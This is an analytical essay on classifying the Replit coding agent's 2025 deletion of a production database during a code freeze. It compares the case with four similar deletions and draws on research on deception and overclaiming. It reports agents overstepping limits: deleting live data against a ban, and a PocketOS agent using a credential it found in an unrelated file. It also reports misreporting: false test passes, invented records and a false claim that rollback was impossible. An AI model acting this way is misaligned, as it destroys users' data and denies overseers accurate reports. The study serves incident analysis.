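Someone classifying the incident can label the deletion without knowing why the agent ran the command. The agent's false statements are harder to label, because the same statement could be an error, a confabulation or a lie, depending on how the agent came to produce it.

### What each term requires

An honest error is a false statement based on wrong or incomplete information, which for a language model comes from its training and context window. A confabulation has no such basis, but it is also not meant to mislead.

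Lying means asserting something one believes to be false in order to mislead. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, find it hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, so their definition of deception does not require a system to have either. They define it as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" to achieve some outcome other than the truth.

One of their examples is Meta's CICERO, a system that played the board game Diplomacy. It agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England protection there. The game transcript is good evidence of deception because it contains both messages in order, showing that the plan came before the promise. Nobody has published a comparable pair of messages from Lemkin's sessions.

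| Term | What it requires | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A wrong or incomplete basis for the statement | A source in the context that supports the statement; a better source changes the answer |
| Confabulation | No basis, and no aim of misleading | Nothing in the context bears on the question; the answer may vary when someone reruns the same input |
| Lying | A belief that the statement is false, and an aim of misleading | The true fact in the model's context or written reasoning before the false statement, plus a reason to mislead |
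| Deception in the functional sense | A pattern of false beliefs that serves an outcome other than truth | Repeated false statements that err in the same useful direction |

Under the functional definition, Park and colleagues count pleasing users and imitating text among the possible outcomes, so a chatbot that repeats a common misconception can qualify as deceptive. On that reading, almost any false statement by a language model is deception, which makes the label too broad to be useful. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), narrows the outcomes to "self-beneficial" ones. For Lemkin's case, a workable test is whether the false statements tend to promote an identifiable outcome, such as making unfinished work look finished.

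*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming without reference to intent. An agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that its own context contradicts, so an investigator only has to compare the message with the log. The term fits the agent's reports about tests but not its statement about rollback, which concerned a feature of Replit's platform rather than the agent's own work.

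### The claim that rollback was impossible

It is hard to see what the agent gained by describing a recoverable loss as permanent. The claim made the damage look bigger, whereas someone covering up a mistake usually makes it look smaller. The agent also admitted the deletion in full on the same day, which left little to conceal, and Lemkin could disprove the claim by trying the rollback feature.

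The false statements may have an innocent explanation. Masad wrote that the agent lacked access to the proper internal documentation, and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reports that Replit would fix this by adding a step to "force" a search of its documentation. Before then, the agent could presumably answer a question about the platform without looking anything up.

The agent's claim that a rollback could not restore the database may have been out of date. Replit launched App History, which saves the database along with the code at each checkpoint, on 15 May 2025, two months before the deletion. Before that, according to Neon, Replit let users roll back their code through git, a standard version-control tool. A model trained on text from before the launch could easily have learned that a rollback restores code but not data, which is true of version control in general.

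Even the July guide might not have made clear that a rollback would cover Lemkin's data. It said that a rollback reverts database changes, but the passage that The Stack quotes ends by saying that a rollback affects "your entire development environment". Someone who had just lost a production database could take this to exclude production data. Only a reader who knew about the shared database could work out that the data was included.

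Masad had a reason to favor this explanation, because missing documentation is less embarrassing than a dishonest product, and he published no record of what the agent could read. The launch date and the guide's wording independently support his account, but they show only that an honest mistake was easy to make.

Coding agents also make this kind of mistake elsewhere. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) classifies 339 false or unsupported claims that agents made to developers in real sessions, 17 of which stated an incorrect rule about how a tool behaves. One agent explained a missing message by claiming that a program never prints it in trial mode, and the user then produced a trial run that contained the message. Like the statement about rollback, this was a confident claim about how someone else's software works, with no obvious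 benefit to the agent.

Journalists repeated the agent's mistake about the rollback, presumably without meaning to mislead anyone. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong as AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) reported on 23 July that Replit "had no rollback features" that could recover the project, several days after Lemkin had reported that the rollback worked. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* reported that there was "no way to reverse the operation", under a headline accusing the agent of lying.

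#### What a defender of the deception reading could answer

The strongest case for deception is that the agent may have been agreeing with Lemkin rather than covering up its mistake. Lemkin was alarmed, and the agent's other replies exaggerated in the same direction, as with "months of work" and the severity score of 95. A model that has learned to please users by agreeing with them might call a loss permanent because that fits the conversation. Park and colleagues classify this tendency as sycophantic deception, a label that would require only the pattern of behavior, not a belief or a plan.

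The sycophancy argument is serious, but it depends on what Lemkin asked. If he asked whether the data was gone for good, a yes would look like agreement, but sycophancy explains much less if he asked neutrally what his options were. Nobody can tell which he asked without his exact prompts.

A less innocent explanation is that the agent steered Lemkin away from rollback to protect its recent work, but this requires that it knew how the feature worked, which Masad denied. According to the July guide, a rollback also discards the "AI conversation context" and every later change. None of the messages that reporters quoted mentions this.

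Error or confabulation therefore explains the claim better than deception. Which of the two it was depends on whether the agent had some basis for what it wrote, such as older knowledge of Replit or a warning from the database tool that the change could not be reverted. According to Fortune, Lemkin came to believe that the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options.

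### The invented records and the false test reports

These statements were wrong in the opposite direction. By Lemkin's account, they made a broken app look as if it worked, which an agent's training could plausibly reward.

The invented records are the more ambiguous of the two. Programmers routinely fill an unfinished app with sample data to check whether its pages display properly. Such data misleads a user only if the agent presents it as real or mixes it with real contacts without saying so. Lemkin complained that the fake data covered up bugs, but no report quotes a message in which the agent described an invented person as real.

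A test report is an explicit claim about work done. If the agent hardcoded the test data, as it later admitted, a pass was no evidence that Lemkin's app worked. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims in which an agent treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. In one case, an agent tested a plugin in a mock-up of the program it was meant for, where it started successfully in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterwards.

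#### How often coding agents overstate their results

Yang and colleagues also sampled 435 work reports from real sessions and checked each one against the records of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). One author annotated the reports and another verified the annotations.

Smyth and colleagues tested the behaviour by giving 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asking each agent to report how it had scoped its review. All the files fitted within every model's context window, and the prompts put no pressure on the agents to cheat. An agent got credit for a file if even one line unique to that file had entered its context. The agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the final response claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did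 not mention the gap. Another language model judged what the responses claimed, while the record of opened files came directly from the transcripts.

Stricter definitions produce much lower rates. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) confirmed only 13 overclaims in 504 steps of coding work by four agents, counting cases such as a claim of completion when no hidden test passed. It found no added markers that would cause a test to be skipped. The two agents whose tool calls could be read automatically had run the tests before their final message in all 288 steps. Coding agents evidently do not fake test results all the time.

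The direction of the errors says more about deception than their number. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, identified nine final reports that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. Four of the nine vouched for code, or a way of running it, that had never run in its final form. If these were random slips, some agents should have reported failure after succeeding. (Understated success may be harder to spot, and 30 reports are not many.)

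Training is a possible cause of the false statements. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with one set of tests visible and another hidden. The gap between the two pass rates, which it uses to measure gaming of the tests, grew with task complexity. Yang and colleagues point out that training rewards may favour correct code and responses that announce completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure. A model could learn from such rewards to make work look successful without ever representing its report as false, and that would be enough for deception in the functional sense.

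#### Optimism or deception?

Much of the false reporting could also be optimism. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent had really made the change, and it apparently didn't notice the flaw until the user complained.

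Hardcoded test data is harder to explain this way. If the agent wrote the values and then reported a successful test, the evidence against its report was probably in its own context, which makes the report an overclaim. But the only evidence of hardcoding in Lemkin's test is the agent's admission. The research makes his complaint credible but can't confirm it, because it mostly concerns newer models than the two that ran his sessions, and none of it used Replit's scaffolding.

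### Why the confession is weak evidence of motive

An agent's admission of what it did is easier to check than its explanation of why. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and the records were good enough to classify the problem in 339. Earlier researchers had already marked these cases as inaccurate reporting, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often admissions in general are true. The study didn't test any agent's stated motive.

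The same division applies to the Replit agent's confession. Masad confirmed the deletion, and the rule that the agent quoted did exist, but there is no similar support for the agent's claim that it "panicked".

#### The questions supplied much of the answer

In his question, which began "So you deleted", Lemkin had already stated the act, its extent, the lack of permission and the freeze. An agent could agree with all of it without consulting any record. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin then pressed the agent on why this had happened, and that it said in one reply that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

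The agent's explanations don't fit together well either. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent also said it had assumed the push would be safe, which would be a mistake in reasoning rather than panic. Both might be partly true of a person, but there is no independent evidence of either in the agent's case.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke used the episode to argue against extracting confessions at all. In *Do not yell at the language model*, he infers from the repeated talk of lying in Lemkin's posts that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent until it admitted making things up. Goedecke argues that a model continues the conversation it is given, so each admission of incompetence makes it more likely that the next reply will come from an incompetent-sounding character and that further mistakes will follow. He ran no experiment, and his account of how Lemkin treated the agent is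 only an inference. Still, Lemkin did have the agent write an apology, and the description "lazy and deceptive" dates from before the deletion.

Some models confess to things they have no particular tendency to do. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked three models about behaviours they hadn't been trained to show, with 40 questions about each behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about four of these behaviours, including inventing citations and promoting itself. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of these confessions may not be entirely false, since an ordinary model can invent citations without special training. Because the rates differ so much between models, they can't be assumed to hold for Claude.

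#### What experiments on introspection found

The confession would be better evidence if models could observe their own processing. Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using several models, including the two behind Lemkin's sessions. He recorded a model's internal activity on one kind of text, such as text in capitals, subtracted its activity on ordinary text, and added the difference to its activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Lindsey calls failures of introspection "the norm" and warns that even when models detect a concept correctly, they may make up the details they add.

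Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Lemkin's question because it involved an earlier output. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended when he also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity. So a model can sometimes draw on its earlier internal states when it explains an output. This is the best experimental support for taking the confession seriously, but it is weak because the experiment concerned a single word in the turn just before. Lemkin asked about a command that had apparently run between two sessions, and it isn't known whether the earlier exchange was still in the model's context.

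*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether the injection experiments show introspection at all. The researchers added trials in which they injected nothing and used only the wording of the prompt to push a model towards a concept. Four open models often still reported an injection, even after being told to distinguish injection from prompting. The models may have detected that something was unusual without being able to tell what. The researchers couldn't run the test on Claude because its internal activity is not accessible outside Anthropic.

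Self-reports also depend heavily on what the prompt says about them. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model reported injected concepts in 0.3% of cases by default and in 39.9% after reading a document that argued AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%, so the document improved the model's reports. Given such a large effect from one document, a day of accusations might also change a model's answers about itself, without necessarily making them more accurate.

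However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help predict that behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. It adds that this doesn't confirm that the explanations contain the real criteria behind a decision. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that this kind of privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

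People can also be wrong about why they acted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites 1977 experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. Investigators still ask people for their motives, but they compare the answer with what the person did and knew at the time. Records of what the Replit agent did and knew are missing. Lemkin said in his video that the agent had admitted lying on purpose, but that admission is also an unverified account of its own motives, so it can't establish that a false test report was a lie.

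### Lemkin's later view

Lemkin later used the word "lie" more loosely. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie" (the quotation marks are in the published text) and called this "as much a feature as a bug". He added that, knowing this, he would have challenged the agent.

The programmer Simon Willison had earlier defended the loose use of "lie" in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, which argues that the public needs a plain warning that these systems make things up, and that debating the right word gets in the way. The usage makes sense as a warning, but it doesn't help a classifier, because a "lie" in this sense includes every confabulation. Lemkin's remark to Fortune is best coded as a statement about reliability. His July posts made the stronger allegation that the agent had hidden what it did.

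Challenging the agent might not have helped much either, because if Goedecke is right, an agent under pressure may withdraw a true statement as readily as a false one. Lemkin found out whether rollback would work by trying it.

### A label for each statement

Since deception is the less likely explanation, the rollback claim on its own belongs in subdomain 3.1 of the MIT scheme (false information) rather than 7.1 (an AI pursuing its own goals). The test reports fit 7.1 better than anything else in the episode does, because that definition includes systems that learn to exploit their training signal, but the evidence is too thin to prefer 7.1 over 7.3 with any confidence.

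| Statement | Best label | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback was impossible | Honest error or confabulation | Fairly high that it was one of the two; low on which | A log showing that the agent had read how rollback worked before it denied that it would |
| False test reports | Overclaim; deception-like behaviour in the functional sense | Moderate for the overclaim; low to moderate for deception; low for lying | The test code, the record of the run and the agent's original report |
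| Invented records | Fabricated data, purpose unknown | Moderate that the agent invented them; low that it did so to mislead | A message presenting the records as real, or a request from Lemkin for sample data |
| Alleged hiding of the deletion | None, because no report quotes a concealing message | Not applicable | A message in which the agent denied or disguised the deletion |
| Confession: what the agent did | Accurate on the deletion and the broken rule; wrong on "months of work" | High | A database log that contradicts the deletion |
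| Confession: why it did it | Probably confabulation, shaped by leading questions | Moderate; high that it can't establish a motive | Reasoning that the agent wrote before the command and that matches its later account |

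## Checking the labels against similar deletions

A classifier can check whether a label is consistent by comparing the case with others that caused the same kind of harm but differ in one respect. The label should change if that difference is relevant and stay the same otherwise. If the label records why an agent failed, for example, a different product name shouldn't change it, but a user's permission for the command might. The classifier should decide before the comparison which differences matter under the scheme's definitions, because almost any difference can seem relevant afterwards.

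Real cases rarely differ in just one respect, but four other deletions by coding agents are similar enough to Lemkin's for a useful comparison. The AI Incident Database's editors link his entry to only one of them, the Gemini CLI case. The database also suggests related incidents automatically, based on similar wording, but these suggestions are little help. Those for the PocketOS deletion include an incident in which a security robot ended up in a fountain.

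### Four other deletions

A few days after Lemkin lost his data, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent could change files on his computer, and as far as the reports show, he had not forbidden anything relevant. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. The database's *Incident 1178* records that the moves then overwrote all but one file. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file probably replaced the one before. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes the agent telling Gupta that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically". The files reportedly could not be recovered. The database's entry links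 to what is said to be a record of the full session. Nobody has published such a record for Lemkin's case.

In November 2025 a Greek photographer, Tassos M, was using Google's Antigravity to build a photo-sorting app. While clearing a project cache, the agent ran a command that deleted his entire D: drive, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026). Tassos had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). When he asked whether he had given it permission to delete everything, the agent said no, called itself "horrified" and apologised. Nobody has reported that the agent made a false statement about the damage. Tassos couldn't recover the files, but he had copies of most on another drive.

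The DataTalks.Club deletion of February 2026 involved Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform, described the loss on his blog alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove only the duplicates, then copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder and said it would run "terraform destroy". He didn't stop it, and the command deleted the live platform. When asked where the database was, the agent correctly answered that it had been deleted. Amazon's cloud service restored the data 24 hours later.

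In April 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test version of PocketOS, software for car rental firms, when a login failed. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent searched for another credential and found one in an unrelated file. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, along with the backups stored there, in nine seconds. Nobody had asked for a deletion. In its confession, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test version, and quoted a standing rule against destructive git commands. No report mentions a false statement by the agent before the confession. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Mahmoud Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog,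 that the company later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

### The same MIT labels with and without a ban

The Antigravity and PocketOS entries have the same machine-assigned labels as Lemkin's: subdomain 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness), AI as the entity, post-deployment, and unintentional. Archived copies of the Gemini CLI and DataTalks.Club entries have no MIT labels, but the classifier may have added some since.

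The three cases received the same label, although they differ in the respects that matter most in Lemkin's case. Tassos had banned nothing, PocketOS had a general rule against destructive commands, and Lemkin had banned all changes. Only Lemkin's agent is known to have made a false statement about recovery.

The ban didn't change the label, which is consistent with the scheme's definitions. Subdomain 7.1 requires an AI to have a goal of its own, and breaking a rule doesn't show that it has one. The false statement couldn't change the label either, because each incident gets only one subdomain and the deletion determined it.

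PocketOS is the hardest of the three to place in 7.3. Its agent met an obstacle and looked for another credential, which is much more like overriding its limits, and nobody has documented anything similar in Lemkin's case. But the agent was apparently trying to get past the login failure and finish its task, so the evidence doesn't point to a separate goal. In addition, the rule it quoted was about git commands, and deleting a Railway volume isn't one. Even so, a classifier who would move Lemkin's case to 7.1 because the agent broke the freeze should also move PocketOS, where the evidence for 7.1 is stronger.

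The similar deletions also make the false statement about rollback look less like a special attempt to mislead, because coding agents seem inclined to describe a loss as final when they apologise for it. The Gemini CLI agent called its failure "irreversible", and Gupta's files do seem to be gone. The PocketOS agent described deleting a volume as the most irreversible action possible, but Railway recovered Crane's data. That remark was still more defensible than what Lemkin's agent told him, because it was a general one and Railway's interface offered no undo at the time.

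The wording of the questions may matter too. Grigorev asked only where his database was and got a plain answer, while Tassos asked about permission and got an emotional apology. That fits the argument that users' questions shape agents' confessions, but two exchanges with different models are weak evidence.

#### What the editor's text adds

Daniel Atherton edited all five entries, and his descriptions distinguish the cases better than the labels do. In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1469*, on PocketOS, mentions a "broadly scoped API token" (a credential with more access than its purpose required), and *Incident 1424*, on DataTalks.Club, says that the destroy command "was allowed to run". Both phrases identify a cause outside the model. The Replit description doesn't, because it leaves out the shared database.

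The Replit title is the only one of the five that contains the word "unauthorized". The word's computer security sense would fit the PocketOS deletion better, because that agent used a credential nobody had given it for the task.

The fields for the parties involved are less consistent. The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club entries name Anthropic as a developer and list the customer as a deployer, while the Replit entry does neither. The Antigravity entry, created in March 2026, also lists its user only as a harmed party, so a change in practice over time doesn't fully explain the difference.

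### Do the facts justify the OECD's different wording?

The OECD monitor's language models attributed Lemkin's loss to "malfunction and misuse." OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* attributes Grigorev's loss to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards" in its summary and to the system's "use and malfunction" in its reasons.

The facts support placing more responsibility on the user in Grigorev's case. Claude had advised him to keep the new project separate from the existing one, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He said in a later Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he had turned off the agent's permission checks. He also knew the destroy command was coming. Lemkin, by contrast, had forbidden changes, but his platform gave him no way to enforce the ban. If either entry should be labeled "misuse", it is Grigorev's.

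Grigorev later told Rootly that he, too, had ordered the agent not to touch production, and to show him a list before deleting anything. In his original post, he described the aim of sparing production but did not mention that order. The accounts also differ on the agent's last message. In the post, the agent says it *will* run the command, while in the interview it suggests doing so and he agrees. Anyone classifying the incident would have to decide whether he approved the deletion or merely failed to prevent it. The OECD entry mentions neither the order nor the approval.

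The word "overreliance" probably comes from Grigorev, who wrote that he had been "overly reliant" on the agent and that the incident was his fault. Fortune (2026) traced the root cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Both descriptions are accurate, but a classifier would choose different labels based on each.

In the Antigravity case, the user, Tassos, also relied on an agent that could act without approval, yet OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) attributes the deletion to a tool that "malfunctioned" and mentions his reliance on it only as background. One difference between the cases supports this attribution, which is that Antigravity's command had the wrong target, while Terraform deleted exactly what its state file listed. But the entry also says that the agent deleted the drive "without prompting" and bypassed safeguards, and it omits that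 Tassos had switched off the approval step.

The facts don't support the milder wording for PocketOS. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* says that the agent "mistakenly" deleted the data after "misinterpreting a routine task". By Crane's account, the agent was mistaken about which data the volume held, but it went beyond the task rather than misreading it. The reasons given in the entry refer to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete, which is closer to the facts. Neither passage mentions the standing rule or the overly powerful credential.

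"Misinterpreting" would better describe the Gemini CLI deletion, where the agent treated a failed command as a success. The OECD's model-generated description is that the system malfunctioned, which is also fair. However, OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines Gupta's loss with a separate security flaw that could expose users' data. That flaw is the likelier reason that the entry's harm types include human rights as well as property.

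"Malfunction and misuse" may be little more than a stock phrase. The monitor's models used it again in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), which concerns agents that escaped containment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Since the models applied the same phrase to that attack and to the loss of a business contacts database, readers can't learn much from it about the cause of either.

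The monitor's field for the system's task is more plainly inconsistent. All five cases involve a coding agent that ran commands, but the Gemini CLI and Antigravity entries list only content generation. The Replit and DataTalks.Club entries add chatbots, and the PocketOS entry adds "Goal-driven organisation".

The monitor is also unreliable on whether lost data was recovered. It calls the losses in the Gemini CLI and Antigravity cases irreversible, which is correct for the deleted files, but it wrongly describes Lemkin's as permanent. It reports "significant data loss" for both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS without mentioning that the data was recovered. The PocketOS entry may predate Railway's recovery, but Grigorev announced the DataTalks.Club recovery in the same post that described the deletion.

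| Case | Ban on the action | Access | False statement about damage or recovery | Data | MIT labels | OECD's wording on cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, on all changes | Development and live data shared one database | Yes, about rollback | Restored | 7.3, AI, unintentional | "Malfunction and misuse" |
| Gemini CLI | None reported | User's files | None reported | Not recovered | None in archived copy | "Malfunction" |
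| Antigravity | None reported | User's drives, with approval switched off | None reported | Not recovered; most also stored elsewhere | 7.3, AI, unintentional | "Malfunctioned" |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, by the user's later account | Live infrastructure, with permission checks off | None reported | Restored after 24 hours | None in archived copy | "Overreliance and insufficient safeguards" |
| PocketOS | General rule on destructive git commands | Credential with account-wide access | None reported | Restored | 7.3, AI, unintentional | "Misinterpreting a routine task" |

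### How little four cases can prove

In these cases, neither a ban nor a false statement changed the MIT labels. The OECD mentions both in its summary of Lemkin's case, describing the false statement as "fabricated data", but still attributes the incident mainly to a malfunction.

The agreement among the MIT labels is weak evidence about how a ban affects the classifier's label. About 97% of the database's domain 7 incidents are labelled 7.3, so three drawn at random from that domain would all have that label about 91% of the time (0.97 cubed). Only two of the three labelled cases involved any kind of ban. Even if a ban changed the label half the time, there would be a one in four chance that neither label changed.

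The labels aren't independent of each other either. In its reasons for the Gemini CLI entry, the OECD mentions a similar loss caused by another coding agent, probably Replit's, and treats it as making the harm more significant. The AI Incident Database's entry on Antigravity includes an article from The Register that retells Lemkin's case and says that Replit lied. The models that labelled these later cases may therefore have been given text that also described Lemkin's.

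A better test would change one fact at a time. Someone with access to the MIT classifier could give it the press reports on Lemkin's case several times as published, then with every mention of the freeze removed, and then with the freeze restored but the false statements removed. If the label stayed at 7.3 throughout, that would be much stronger evidence that neither fact affects it.
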